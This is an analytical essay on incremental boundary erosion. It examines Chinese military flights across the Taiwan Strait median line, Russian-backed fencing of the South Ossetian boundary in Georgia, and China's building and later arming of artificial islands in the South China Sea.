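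Governments may also adjust at a different speed from individuals. A new minister inherits the current border and may never have felt the earlier loss, which would make a government adjust faster than any one official. But governments keep maps, treaties and legal claims, which can preserve the old reference point. Kennedy accepted the Berlin Wall in practice but still insisted on the city's four-power status.

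A government can also go back to its old reference point, as Chamberlain arguably did in Birmingham after the fall of Prague, when he counted up the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland again.

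## Repeating a crossing until it is routine: the Taiwan Strait median line

The median line runs down the middle of the strait between the Chinese mainland and Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people that Beijing claims as Chinese territory. China has eroded the line by repeatedly flying fighters across it. Germany kept soldiers in the places it took, so Chamberlain could point to those places afterwards, but a fighter that crosses the line flies home and leaves nothing for anyone to remove. Each crossing takes almost nothing from Taiwan, but thousands of them have made such flights routine.

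### A line that rested on habit

General Benjamin O. Davis Jr., who commanded the American Thirteenth Air Force from Taipei, drew the median line in 1955 after a series of air battles, according to Taiwan Today. A 2020 Taipei Times editorial says the two sides tacitly agreed, under American pressure, not to cross it. The line has no legal standing, so the main evidence of it was that pilots kept to their own side.

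According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), no Chinese military aircraft crossed the median line between 1955 and 1999. Some crossed in 1999, after Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with Beijing as "special state-to-state" relations, but for the next twenty years China largely kept to its side again. Beijing even bargained over the line. When Wang Yi, later China's foreign minister, ran its Taiwan Affairs Office, he proposed abolishing it to make room for more airline flights. Taipei replied that this was possible only if Beijing renounced the use of force.

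Neither Taiwan nor the United States had announced that it would go to war over the median line, so it was never a declared threshold like Kennedy's in Berlin. Western warships sail through the strait to show that it is international, not to defend the median line, according to a Reuters analysis in BusinessWorld. China could therefore cross the line without testing anyone's promise to fight.

### From one crossing to hundreds

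On 31 March 2019 two Chinese J-11 fighters crossed the median line, and Taiwan sent up fighters to meet them. Taipei called the crossing deliberate. US Health Secretary Alex Azar visited Taiwan in August 2020, and Under Secretary of State Keith Krach visited in September. China sent several waves of aircraft across the line during Krach's visit. On 21 September Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that "there is no so-called median line", Taiwan News reported. Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, called this equivalent to destroying the status quo, according to AFP's *China 'must back off', says Taiwan* (2020). By early October Taiwan's defence minister had counted 49 crossings that year, the most in any year since 1990, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese warplanes make most median line crossings in 30 years* (2020).

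Beijing had now denied that the line existed, but for almost two years its pilots mostly stayed behind it. Shattuck (2022), in *The PLA Air Force Erases the Taiwan Strait Centerline*, found only a few crossings between September 2020 and August 2022. Chinese aircraft instead flew into the southwestern corner of Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where Taiwan wants to identify and track every aircraft. The zone extends well beyond Taiwan's airspace, and this corner is farthest from the main island. These flights were not necessarily an immediate threat, but they probably accustomed people to a constant Chinese presence in the zone before the flights moved closer.

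Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022. China then held its largest exercise yet around the island and fired at least four missiles over it. That month more than 440 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defense identification zone, and more than 300 of them crossed the median line. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts over 500 crossings by the end of the year, so August probably accounted for more than half.

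A sudden surge of Chinese flights during a crisis broke the old habit of staying behind the median line, and repeated crossings then kept the habit from returning. The crossings continued after Pelosi's one-day visit and the military exercise had ended. This sequence complicates the idea that frequency alone ended respect for the line.

Later steps have been smaller. Chinese drones have often been the first to enter areas that crewed aircraft had avoided. In July 2026 a Chinese military helicopter crossed the line, apparently for the first time, according to Focus Taiwan's *In apparent 1st, PLA chopper crosses Taiwan Strait median line* (2026).

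### The airliners on route M503

China has also moved civil aviation towards the line, without crossing it. In January 2015 it consulted Taiwan about M503, a new airline route over the strait intended to relieve congestion on inland routes between Shanghai and Guangzhou. Taiwan objected, and as a compromise China moved the route further west, opened it only to southbound flights and, according to another Taipei Times (2018) editorial, agreed not to seek northbound routes without consulting Taiwan first.

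In 2018 China opened the route to northbound flights without Taiwan's agreement. In early 2024, soon after Lai Ching-te won Taiwan's presidential election, it moved the route back to the track it had first proposed, which comes within 7.8 kilometres of the median line. At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers that distance in about half a minute, which leaves Taiwan's radar operators little time to distinguish a stray airliner from a military aircraft using the route as cover.

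By 2024, China had reversed all three concessions it made in 2015. Each reversal had an ordinary commercial explanation and put nobody on Taiwan's side of the line. Taiwan could protest but had no proportionate response.

### What the flight counts include

Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense has reported on Chinese flights almost daily since September 2020. It counts sorties, so an aircraft that flies twice counts twice. One figure covers aircraft that crossed the median line or entered the identification zone. Since August 2022 the ministry has also counted aircraft detected nearby that did neither.

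Many tallies misleadingly label the first figure "median line crossings". Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense uses the phrase "the median line and its extension", as in *Defense News 2025.10.07* (2025), which seems to include flights around the end of the line into the southwestern corner. That would explain why *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024* (Ma and Tang, 2025) lists 953 crossings for 2021, when hardly any aircraft crossed the line in the strait itself.

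The table uses this broad count. The 2020 figure comes from a report by Taiwan's ruling party, covered by the Taipei Times (2026). The 2025 figures come from UDN's *中共擾台軍機減半 南華早報：因美中關係改善* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a South China Morning Post article. The 2026 figures come from Ho and Morris (2026), writing for the Asia Society.

| Period | Crossed the line or entered the zone | All aircraft detected | Source |
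|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | no count | Taipei Times |
| 2021 | 953 | no count | Ma and Tang |
| 2022 | 1,732 | from August only | Ma and Tang |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,711 | Ma and Tang |
| 2024 | 3,070 | 5,105 | Ma and Tang |
| 2025 | 3,782 | 5,461 | UDN |
| 1 January to 19 August 2026 | 1,257 | 1,763 | Ho and Morris |

Janes, a defence publisher, gives 3,615 flights into the zone for 2024, about 18 percent more than Ma and Tang count. The ruling party's report gives a fifteenfold rise from 2020 to 2025, but it appears to switch from the narrower count to all detected aircraft in 2023. The narrower count rose about tenfold.

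The two columns also show that Chinese pilots flew about as often in 2024 as in 2023 but went further. China flew only 394 more sorties near Taiwan, while the number that crossed the line or entered the zone rose by 1,367. Ma and Tang also counted the days with at least one such flight, which rose from 240 in 2021 to 313 of the 366 days in 2024.

### Paying to answer every flight

In the ten-slice example, the defender's only response was too large. Taiwan could respond on about the right scale by sending up a fighter to meet each intruder, but it had to pay for this every time. By October 2020 the air force and navy had spent more than NT$30 billion, or 8.7 percent of the defence budget, on monitoring and intercepting Chinese aircraft. This included nearly 3,000 sorties, at roughly NT$10 million each if the ships' share is counted. At that price, sending up one fighter for each of the 3,782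 aircraft in 2025 would have cost about NT$38 billion.

Intercepting an aircraft also doesn't stop the next one from coming. China uses the flights to learn how quickly Taiwan responds, according to The Strategist's *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* (2026), and Ma and Tang point out that the interceptions give Chinese pilots realistic training.

In March 2021 Taiwan's defence ministry decided to stop scrambling fighters against every intruding aircraft and to track some with ground-based missile units instead. This made sense because its ageing fighters were expensive to maintain, but scrambling them had also been a visible sign that an intrusion was unusual. A defender that saves money by responding less helps make intrusions routine, and the challenger can cause this reduced response just by flying more often.

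Taiwan has tried to keep the flights visible by publishing daily reports on them. When the reports began in 2020, they included maps of flight paths and photographs of the aircraft. The Foreign Policy Research Institute praises this openness but criticises the defence ministry for later removing the aircraft types and exact paths. It also notes that Japan and the Philippines now publish similar reports, so Taiwan has to compete for attention. The reports provide a record of the flights, but after several years few people outside Taiwan are likely to read them as news.

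### Where the effective line lies now

TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* explains that Taiwan can monitor aircraft that cross the median line but may intercept them only if they enter its national airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast. In October 2022 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that Taiwan would treat a Chinese aircraft's entry into that airspace as a first strike. Until then, "first strike" had meant firing shells or missiles.

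The new threshold is clearer than the old one, because international law recognises territorial airspace and the minister attached a consequence to crossing it. It is also closer to Taiwan than the median line, by about 40 kilometres at the strait's narrowest point. A fighter flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under three minutes.

China has already sent balloons, which the rule does not easily cover. Taiwan began reporting them in December 2023, and although some flew directly over the island and its military bases, it did not treat them as an attack. Large exercises have also moved closer. The Hans India's *Chinese military aircraft incursions near Taiwan increased 15-fold in last five years* cites a ruling party report that found exercise zones repeatedly approached the 12-mile limit in 2025.

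### Beijing's account

Beijing denies that it is eroding a boundary because, in its view, Taiwan is part of China and the strait has no boundary to cross. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), a monthly review from George Mason University, reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson called training around the island "natural and justified" in October 2026.

China's legal case for crossing the median line is stronger than it may look, because it doesn't depend on the claim to Taiwan. Washington maintains that ships and aircraft of all countries may pass freely through the strait outside territorial waters, which would allow Chinese fighters to fly there too. In *Taiwan Strait dispute*, Tian (2022), a Chinese legal expert, rejects the term "international waters" for the strait. On either view, crossing the line is lawful. Taiwan complains that China abandoned a tacit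 arrangement that had helped to prevent clashes, and the lawfulness of the flights does not answer that complaint.

Beijing also presents the flights as responses to what others do. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2020* (2020), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang accuses Washington of seriously violating the one-China principle by sending Azar and Krach to Taiwan. The timing partly supports Beijing's account. Until mid-2022 the largest incursions coincided with events involving Taiwan, and flights fell before its election in January 2024. But Ma and Tang date the 2024 surge to April, the month before Lai took office, and think it followed a training plan. An American visit can explain why a surge began, but not why flights stayed at the new level after the visitor left, unless Beijing regards the whole relationship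 between Taipei and Washington as a continuing offence.

### The fall in flights in 2026

From 1 January to 19 August 2026, Taiwan detected 51 percent fewer Chinese sorties than in the same period of 2025. Connell's monthly figures add up to 2,264 sorties for January to October. The Spanish news agency EFE, cited in Antena 3's *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește* (2026), counted 2,335 by 3 November, 49 percent fewer than a year earlier.

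Analysts had noticed the decline by early February, but it became a puzzle when flights stopped completely for a week from 27 February. Drew Thompson, a former American defence official, said in AP's *What to know about the falloff in China's military flights around Taiwan* (2026) that "uncertainty increases risk." His worry is good evidence that the flights had become normal, since their absence now caused alarm, as two fighters crossing the line had in 2019.

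Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote on X that the drop in flights didn't surprise him, because they fall to almost nothing during China's annual parliamentary meetings. But The Straits Times' *Sharp drop in Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan raises questions* (2026) also reports that Taiwan detected 86 aircraft in the same ten days of 2025. The Strategist doubted several other explanations. A fuel shortage caused by the war in Iran would have grounded aircraft elsewhere too, but they kept flying near Japan and over the South China Sea. Earlier summits between American and Chinese leaders had not reduced the flights. A purge of senior officers should have disrupted the navy as well, but its ships stayed.

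Those objections concern a single week, and the decline lasted much longer. Ho and Morris trace it to the last quarter of 2025, before the dismissals of January 2026 and well before the parliamentary meetings. Better relations with Washington are a more plausible cause of a slower decline. Shi Yinhong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, suggests that China has avoided giving the United States a reason to increase its military support for Taiwan. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military commentator, says that the armed forces have finished establishing control around Taiwan and now train further out in the western Pacific, which would mean that flights fell because the earlier ones had achieved their purpose. Bloomberg's *China Sends Fewer Flights Near Taiwan in Sign of Training Shift* (2026) also considers a change in training.

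The median line has not regained its role as a boundary. The share of detected aircraft that crossed it or entered the zone was 71.3 percent in both years. In October 2026, 137 aircraft crossed the median line, nearly three times the total for the first nine months of 2020, which was a thirty-year record. Sorties that month were 27 percent below the previous October, so the month counted as fairly quiet, but a defender still using 2019 as the reference point would not have seen it that way.

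China has begun to repeat the method at sea. Taiwan's military detected 457 Chinese government ships, mostly coast guard vessels, in the first 231 days of 2026, up from 183 a year earlier. The increase equals only about 15 percent of the fall in flights, but many of the ships now patrol east of Taiwan, where Ho and Morris found no comparable earlier activity. A coast guard formation went there on 1 June, after Japan and the Philippines announced talks on their maritime boundaries. The coast guard was already calling the patrols "normalized" when a second formation relieved the first on 4 July.

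## Moving a boundary a little at a time: South Ossetia since 2008

Since 2009, Russian border guards and the authorities of South Ossetia, a breakaway region in northern Georgia, have been turning an old administrative boundary into a guarded border. Unlike the challenger in the Taiwan Strait, they leave fence posts behind. They work on a few hundred metres at a time, and in places they have moved the line into land that the Georgian government held.

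### What the ceasefire required

Russia and Georgia fought a short war in August 2008, and Russian forces occupied the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. On 12 August the European Union brokered a six-point ceasefire that committed both sides not to use force and required Russia to withdraw its troops to their positions before the fighting. A further agreement on 8 September specified how to implement the ceasefire. The EU sent at least 200 unarmed monitors, the European Union Monitoring Mission (EUMM), to cover the whole of Georgia.

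Russian forces finished leaving the area around South Ossetia in October 2010, when they withdrew from the village of Perevi, but they stayed inside South Ossetia and Abkhazia. Russia had recognised the two regions as independent states on 26 August 2008, and it stationed up to 3,800 soldiers in each by agreement with their authorities. It could then say that its troops were there with the consent of a foreign government. Bruxelles2's *Patrol with EUMM on the “border” between Georgia and South Ossetia* reported that, more than ten years later, Russia had not withdrawn and the EU monitors still had no access to the regions.

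### From ribbons to fences

What followed is usually called borderization. EUMM (2018) describes three elements: barriers that force people and goods towards official crossing points, patrols that detain anyone who breaks the rules, and a requirement to carry particular documents. The European Court of Human Rights used the same description in *Case of Georgia v. Russia (IV)* (2024).

Marking the boundary tends to go in stages, and men with measuring equipment may come first. In November 2010 EU monitors near the village of Ditsi saw seven armed Russians and South Ossetians escorting three civilians who were measuring the ground, according to Civil.ge's *EU Monitors Concerned over S.Ossetia 'Border Demarcation'* (2010). Nearly three years later the reporter Joseph d'Urso (2013) watched Russians build a fence there. The white ribbons that troops have tied to trees elsewhere are easy to remove,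 but also hard to protest about strongly. Troops have also put up "state border" signs in the middle of crops or ploughed a strip of soil, with wire and motion detectors to follow.

The pace picked up in 2013. By October 2018 the EUMM counted more than 60 kilometres of fences on the South Ossetian side, 20 kilometres of surveillance equipment, over 200 signs, 19 Russian border guard bases and four controlled crossing points. In one of the more consequential moves, made with signs alone, new signs near the villages of Tsitelubani and Orchosani in July 2015 left about a mile of the Baku–Supsa pipeline, which carries Azerbaijani oil to the Black Sea, on the South Ossetian side.

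The table gives other examples. Several come from Eastwatch's *Borderization and territorial claims South Ossetia*, a private site that collects reports from Georgian officials, journalists and activists, so these examples are less certain than the EUMM's own observations.

| Date | Place | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Nikozi | Ploughed strips, some of them across the boundary line | Agenda.ge's *EUMM confirms new lines have been ploughed across the ABL* (2018) |
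| November 2018 | Atotsi | Nearly 400 metres of new fence | EUMM |
| Summer 2021 | Bershueti | About 400 metres of new fence and a sign | Eastwatch |
| January 2022 | Jariasheni | Trenches 20 metres deeper into Georgian-held land than those dug in 2015–16 | Eastwatch |
| September 2022 | Knolevi | Posts and wire along about 560 metres in ten days | Eastwatch |

### What the villages lost

The fence at Bershueti runs beside farmland that Georgia still controls, though the boundary surrounds it on three sides. Eastwatch estimates that 400 metres of wire and a nearby observation post led farmers to stop using 113 hectares for fear of being seized by guards. Villagers call such places "fear zones". The land behind the fence is therefore only part of what the challenger has gained.

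According to Georgian government figures cited in Amnesty International's *Behind Barbed Wire* (2018), fences had divided 34 villages by late 2018, and 800 to 1,000 families had lost some or all of their access to farmland, pasture or woods near South Ossetia. Nobody has complete figures for the amount of land affected. In Jariasheni alone, Georgia's ombudsman found that 60 of 138 families had lost access to some of their land. Amiran Gugutishvili, a 71-year-old farmer, used to sell more than a hundred boxes of apples a year from an orchard that he could now only see through the fence.

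In 2013 Russian servicemen told Davit Vanishvili, an elderly farmer in Khurvaleti, that the boundary line ran through his village. He could stay in his house on the South Ossetian side or leave it for good. He stayed, and relatives passed his pension and medicine through the wire fence at night. A man in Tsitelubani told Amnesty International that he had not seen his sister, who lived five kilometres away, for five years. She could reach him only by a 300-kilometre trip through Russia, which she could not afford.

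People who cross elsewhere risk arrest. The EUMM runs a telephone hotline between the two sides, and between 2011 and September 2018 callers used it 2,741 times over detentions at the edges of both regions. Detentions have since fallen. Georgia counted 74 in 2025, 34 of them on the South Ossetian side, according to Ekho Kavkaza (2026). In The Irish Times' *Georgia's fear zones* (2024), an EUMM official called the fall "a good sign but for the wrong reason", because more barriers and more fear keep people away from the line. Fewer arrests therefore do not show that the situation is improving.

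### A line that nobody agreed

In Soviet times the boundary was an administrative line within Georgia, and villagers crossed it to farm or visit relatives. Kestutis Jankauskas, the head of the EUMM, said in The New York Times' *In Russia's 'Frozen Zone,' a Creeping Border With Georgia* (2016) that the two sides had never agreed where the boundary ran and that its position depended on the map used. Russia was using a map that the Soviet general staff drew in the 1980s.

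South Ossetia also has a larger claim. In 2021 its border commission announced that the present line leaves the region more than 200 square kilometres smaller than it was under the 1922 decree that created it. Russian guards can therefore enforce the smaller claim and look restrained while the larger one stays open.

Some of what Georgians describe as a creeping border may be the enforcement of an old one. In May 2021, painted poles appeared in fields between Tamarasheni and Ghogheti, and some sources placed them on Georgian-held land. Eastwatch found that they followed the boundary on 1980s survey maps. In either case, farmers lost access to tens of hectares.

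The line does not always move in one direction. In early 2023 South Ossetian villagers near Muguti complained that a new fence had handed Georgia a strip 2.5 kilometres long and 500 to 800 metres wide, including their church and cemetery. The authorities said it was only a "veterinary fence" against stray Georgian cattle and removed it in April. This looks more like local confusion than part of a plan. But the EUMM, which has no claim to the land, has confirmed crossings into Georgian-held land, for example at Nikozi.

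Georgia could respond by publishing its own version of the line, but it denies that any border exists there. In May 2021 its State Security Service criticised people who used maps, or phrases such as "moving of the border", because these supported the idea of a border. This position is legally sound, but it leaves Georgia without a limit it can declare and defend, because the only frontier it recognises there is the one with Russia, which Russian troops crossed in 2008.

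### The South Ossetian case

Russia and South Ossetia treat the boundary as an ordinary state border, which a state is entitled to mark. In May 2022 the South Ossetian security authorities described work on a 700-metre stretch as a "unilateral arrangement" of the border that complied with international law. They say the ploughed strips stop wildfires. Few governments accept that the boundary is a state border. According to OC Media's *Tbilisi says Russia advances annexation steps in Georgia* (2026), only Venezuela, Nicaragua, Syria and Nauru have joined Russia in recognising South Ossetia.

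The South Ossetian envoy, Kochiev, made a more practical argument, reported in Agenda.ge's *Russian-occupied Tskhinvali says ‘borderisation’ of Georgia will continue*. He said that marking the line helps local people avoid detention, fines and court because they will know where it is. The Court's finding that people sometimes crossed because they could not tell where the boundary lay gives this some support, but they need the protection only because the same authorities arrest them for crossing.

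### Who put up the signs

In August 2019 EU monitors examined markings on trees in the forest between Chorchana, on the Georgian side, and Tsnelisi. The monitors judged the markings to be borderization, but their mission, EUMM, reported that nobody had claimed responsibility. Between 20 and 24 August Georgia's interior ministry set up an observation post about 240 metres inside its own territory. South Ossetian forces then put up positions, signs and flags up to 1.3 kilometres beyond the line that local people had traditionally recognised.

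The Georgian post was about as proportionate a response as a government could make, but South Ossetia retaliated in September by closing its crossing points indefinitely, which cut off the mostly Georgian district of Akhalgori from medical care and pensions. Nearly two years later its delegates were still demanding that Georgia remove the post. When The Irish Times visited in 2024, the two official crossing points were open for only about ten days a month.

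South Ossetian forces were the visible actors throughout, which gave Russia some distance from the dispute. About 900 Russian border guards serve in South Ossetia, and the EU Monitoring Mission calls Russian guards the main force protecting the "borders" of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. The ambiguity still helps Russia, because Georgia would first have to decide whether Moscow, local security forces or a private individual had put up a sign. If Georgia complained to the South Ossetian authorities as a government, it would go some way towards recognising them.

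The monitors can do little to clear this up, because they see only one side. They use satellite images and cameras mounted on tall masts and under a tethered balloon. These can show where a trench is but are much less useful for finding out who ordered it.

### Why Georgia has not torn the fences down

Georgian police could cut a few hundred metres of wire in an afternoon, but they would then face Russian guards backed by thousands of soldiers. The 2008 war shows how dangerous that could be. According to *Salami Tactics*, separatist attacks provoked President Mikheil Saakashvili into the assault on South Ossetia that Vladimir Putin used as a pretext for invading. In 2010 Saakashvili promised the European Parliament that Georgia would not use force to recover its breakaway regions.

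Georgia also could not expect anyone to fight beside it. In 2008 the United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the country had spent 45 years avoiding a military confrontation with Russia and he saw no reason to change that. Most of Maass's five conditions for salami tactics were therefore present, and the land each new fence takes is worth much less than South Ossetia was.

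A small use of force by Georgia could also damage its case abroad. Becker argues in *Incremental Escalation as a Cost-Avoidance Instrument in International Conflicts* that outside observers who missed a minor provocation may blame the state that responds to it. Becker also argues that long, low-level conflicts lose media attention. Few foreign editors will send a reporter to cover another 400 metres of wire.

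Georgia's refusal to fight only partly explains its response. Activists who film the boundary works accuse the government of a policy of "non-irritation" towards Moscow. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, has declined to join most Western sanctions over Ukraine. Georgia is so small that its sanctions would probably not have led Russia to move any fences, but joining might have made it easier to ask for Western help.

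### What protest and the Court achieved

Georgia's standard response to a new fence is to activate the hotline, notify the EUMM, and raise the matter at local incident-prevention meetings and at the international talks in Geneva. It did all this in August 2022 over works near the villages of Okona and Gremiskhevi, as Civil.ge's *Security Services Condemn ‘Borderization’ Along Tskhinvali Occupation Line* reports. The State Security Service said the works continued a process that had begun in April 2021.

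The procedure has protected people better than land. Hotline calls have helped to free detainees and get patients to hospital, and the meetings have produced cooperation on farming. Shooting incidents were fairly frequent in the first years after the war and continued well into 2012, but later became rare. The EUMM reasonably claims some of the credit, although Russia also had little reason to shoot while it could build undisturbed.

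Georgia's strongest response was legal. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that, in both South Ossetia and Abkhazia, Russia was responsible for a pattern of unlawful killing, ill-treatment and detention, for unlawful limits on movement and on access to homes and land, and for denying schooling in Georgian. The findings include acts by the local authorities as well as by Russian agents, so Russia did not escape responsibility by presenting local forces as the actors. The Court held that the two regions' authorities could not lawfully arrest people or restrict their movement, so it did not need to decide exactly where the boundary ran.

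Russia had left the Council of Europe, to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, in 2022, and filed nothing on the merits in *Case of Georgia v. Russia (IV)* (2025). The judges therefore heard only one side's evidence, but they did not accept all of it. Georgia claimed compensation for 51 victims of killing or life-threatening force, and the Court allowed the claim for 20 of them.

The award of October 2025 came to about €253 million. Of this, €224 million is for 23,000 Georgians who fled in 2008 and could not return to their homes, and another €20 million is for schoolchildren. Less than €9 million is for the deaths, ill-treatment, detentions and restrictions on crossing, including €2,000 for each person unlawfully detained, although people often connect the whole award with the fences. The judgment became final in January 2026. Russia remains legally bound to pay, but its former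 fellow members of the Council of Europe have little leverage over it.

### Fences and treaties in 2026

The building has continued. The Insider's *Georgian intelligence accuses Russia of preparing to annex occupied Abkhazia* compared the State Security Service's annual reports and found 45 cases of borderization near South Ossetia in 2024 and 55 in 2025. A repaired fence may count the same as a new one, so these figures don't measure how much land the work took.

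Russia has tightened its control behind the fence. On 9 May 2026 it signed an agreement with South Ossetia to coordinate foreign, defence and border policy. According to JAMnews' *Changes in Tskhinvali mark new stage of Russia's annexation* (2026), the agreement also lets citizens of either side hold office in the other. Marat Kambolov, an official from the neighbouring Russian region of North Ossetia, became South Ossetia's prime minister and then its acting president. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian rights group, sees the agreements of 2008, 2015 and 2026 as successive stages of annexation.

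Georgia's foreign minister also called the agreement a step towards annexation, but parliament rejected a proposed special resolution about it. Britain, France, Germany and Italy condemned Russia's actions on 7 August, according to the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA. Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze has since ruled out restoring diplomatic relations until Russia withdraws its recognition of the two regions.

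If Russia annexed South Ossetia, Moscow would regard the fences as its own border and cutting one as an attack on Russia. Vanishvili died in 2021. His wife, Valia, stayed in the house behind the wire until she died in May 2026, nine days after the signing in Moscow.

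## Building first and arming later: China's islands in the South China Sea

Since late 2013 China has built islands on reefs in the South China Sea that other states also claim. Georgian police could in principle pull up a fence post, but nobody has a practical way to remove an island. China made the land first, then added runways and buildings, and only later brought in weapons.

The reefs belong to two main groups. The Spratly Islands lie between Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines. Those three countries, China and Taiwan each occupy some of them. The Paracel Islands lie further north, between Vietnam and the Chinese island of Hainan. China has controlled the Paracels since a brief battle there with South Vietnam in 1974.

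### Dredging, 2013 to 2015

China began by building huts on stilts on Mischief Reef in the Spratlys in 1995, assuring other governments that they were shelters for fishermen, according to The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026). The reef lies inside the exclusive economic zone of the Philippines, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it has rights to fish and minerals. China stayed on the reef despite Philippine protests.

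Almost two decades later, dredgers cut sand and coral from the seabed and piled it on reefs until they stood above high tide. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Asia-Pacific Maritime Security Strategy*, published in August 2015, dates the start of the work to December 2013, while the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea* puts it in September. By February 2015 the new land at Fiery Cross Reef was about 3,000 metres long and 200 to 300 metres wide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China expands islands on disputed reefs in South China Sea* (2015). By June China had made more than 2,900 acres of land, or about 12 square kilometres, at seven of its eight Spratly outposts. Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines and Taiwan had together made about 170 acres in forty years.

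China said it had completed the work at the end of June, The Japan Times (2015) reported. In *Vietnam Ramps Up Spratly Island Dredging*, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington think tank's project that tracks the outposts with satellite images, later put the total for 2013 to 2016 at more than 3,200 acres. Either the two American bodies measured differently or China kept adding land after it said it had stopped.

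The Pentagon wrote that China was using "small, incremental steps" to gain control of disputed areas without a military conflict. The United States claims none of the reefs. It had promised to defend the freedom to sail and fly wherever international law allows, and piling sand on a reef didn't stop any ships. Nor did it give China a legal claim to more sea, since an artificial island on a reef that is naturally under water at high tide has at most a 500-metre safety zone. The new islands therefore lay outside the declared threshold, as East Berlin had in 1961.

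### What Xi said in Washington

At a White House news conference with President Xi Jinping on 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama said he had raised "significant concerns" about land reclamation, construction and the militarization of disputed areas. According to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi said that China's construction in the "Nansha Islands" did "not target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization."

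Nansha is the Chinese name for the Spratlys. Xi spoke in Chinese (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), so the English wording is an interpreter's. He did not name a place in the clause about militarization, but it comes right after his clause about the Nansha Islands, and *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that China does not intend to militarize the Spratlys. Xi therefore made no commitment about the Paracels or about Scarborough Shoal, a separate reef near the Philippine coast.

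Xi's statement surprised many American officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. It was also weaker than it sounded, because Xi described an intention, which a government can change, and did not define militarization. China had already said publicly that the outposts would have a military component alongside rescue work, weather forecasting and fishing. So unless its policy had just changed, Xi cannot have meant that the islands would have no military use.

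### From runways to missiles

In April 2016 a Chinese naval patrol aircraft landed on the new runway at Fiery Cross to pick up three sick people. Two years later another military aircraft landed at Subi Reef, by Chinese accounts to evacuate a sick fisherman. Few governments would protest loudly about a medical flight, but each flight showed that the reef's runway could take military aircraft.

China then added guns to the islands. Images from late 2016 showed large anti-aircraft guns on its four smaller Spratly islands, along with what were probably close-in weapons, which shoot down missiles at short range. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative found similar mounts on the three largest, Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief, some with weapons under covers and others still empty.

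By March 2017, each of the three large islands had hangars for 24 combat aircraft and hardened shelters with retractable roofs that looked suited to missile launchers. Fiery Cross and Subi also had large radars. That June, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (2017) reported that China was building very large underground storage structures on all three islands, probably for munitions.

Equipment for jamming military signals was visible on Mischief Reef by February 2018. On 2 May the television channel CNBC, citing American intelligence sources, reported that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on all three large islands during exercises in early April. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative could not say whether the missiles had stayed, because satellite images do not show launchers kept inside shelters. It also pointed out that China had done most of this earlier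 on Woody Island, its main base in the Paracels, including building identical hangars. China had put missiles there in 2016, but Xi's statement did not apply to that island.

### Whether China broke the pledge

American officials thought that China had broken Xi's assurance about militarization. China answers that a state may equip its own territory for self-defence without militarizing it, and that it is the foreign warships and aircraft sent to the area that militarize the sea. *China and US clash over South China Sea* (Bland, 2015) reported that in November 2015, two months after Xi's visit, each side was already accusing the other of militarizing the sea. In 2018 China called its work normal construction and its "inherent right as a sovereign state" (Philstar, 2018).

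China's argument that these weapons are defensive is reasonable for the guns, which can hit little beyond the islands. It is much less convincing for anti-ship cruise missiles, which are built to sink distant ships, or for hangars that could hold 72 combat aircraft. If "defensive" covers those, it is hard to think of a weapon that would count as militarization. The argument also depends on the reefs being Chinese. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that Mischief Reef is part of the Philippine continental shelf, a ruling that China rejects.

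By any ordinary meaning of the word, China had militarized the Spratlys by April 2018 at the latest, even if the missiles were there only for an exercise. It is harder to say whether Xi was lying in 2015. Analysts had watched the naval, air and radar facilities being built since about the spring of that year, so some of the work was probably under way when he spoke. But "does not intend" allowed for a later change of mind, and Chinese officials could cite each American patrol as the reason for it.

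### Sand that stays and weapons that move

China first laid the landfill, which will be there for decades, at a stage when the project looked most like civil engineering. The openly military equipment came later, and mobile missile launchers could have left on the ships that brought them. Had China brought the missiles first, on barges, other governments would have had an obvious military threat to object to and could easily have demanded its removal.

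Reversing the project also became harder as evidence of its purpose improved. In early 2014 a few ships could have blocked a dredger, at some risk of a collision. From mid-2015 undoing the work would have required expelling a Chinese garrison, which had guns by 2017. In the first months of dredging it was still possible to believe that China was building lighthouses and fishing harbours. The length of the runways was a clue, since the Initiative's *Hanoi in High Gear* notes that large military transports and bombers need about 3,000 metres, but airliners use long runways too.

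Some analysts doubt that the islands would be worth much in a war. According to Asia Times, the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2025 that the bases would be vulnerable to American attack. But the same article notes that flights resumed shortly after the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield in 2017, and that China has invested heavily in repairing runways quickly. Even a successful attack would leave the island in place and start the war that both sides had avoided.

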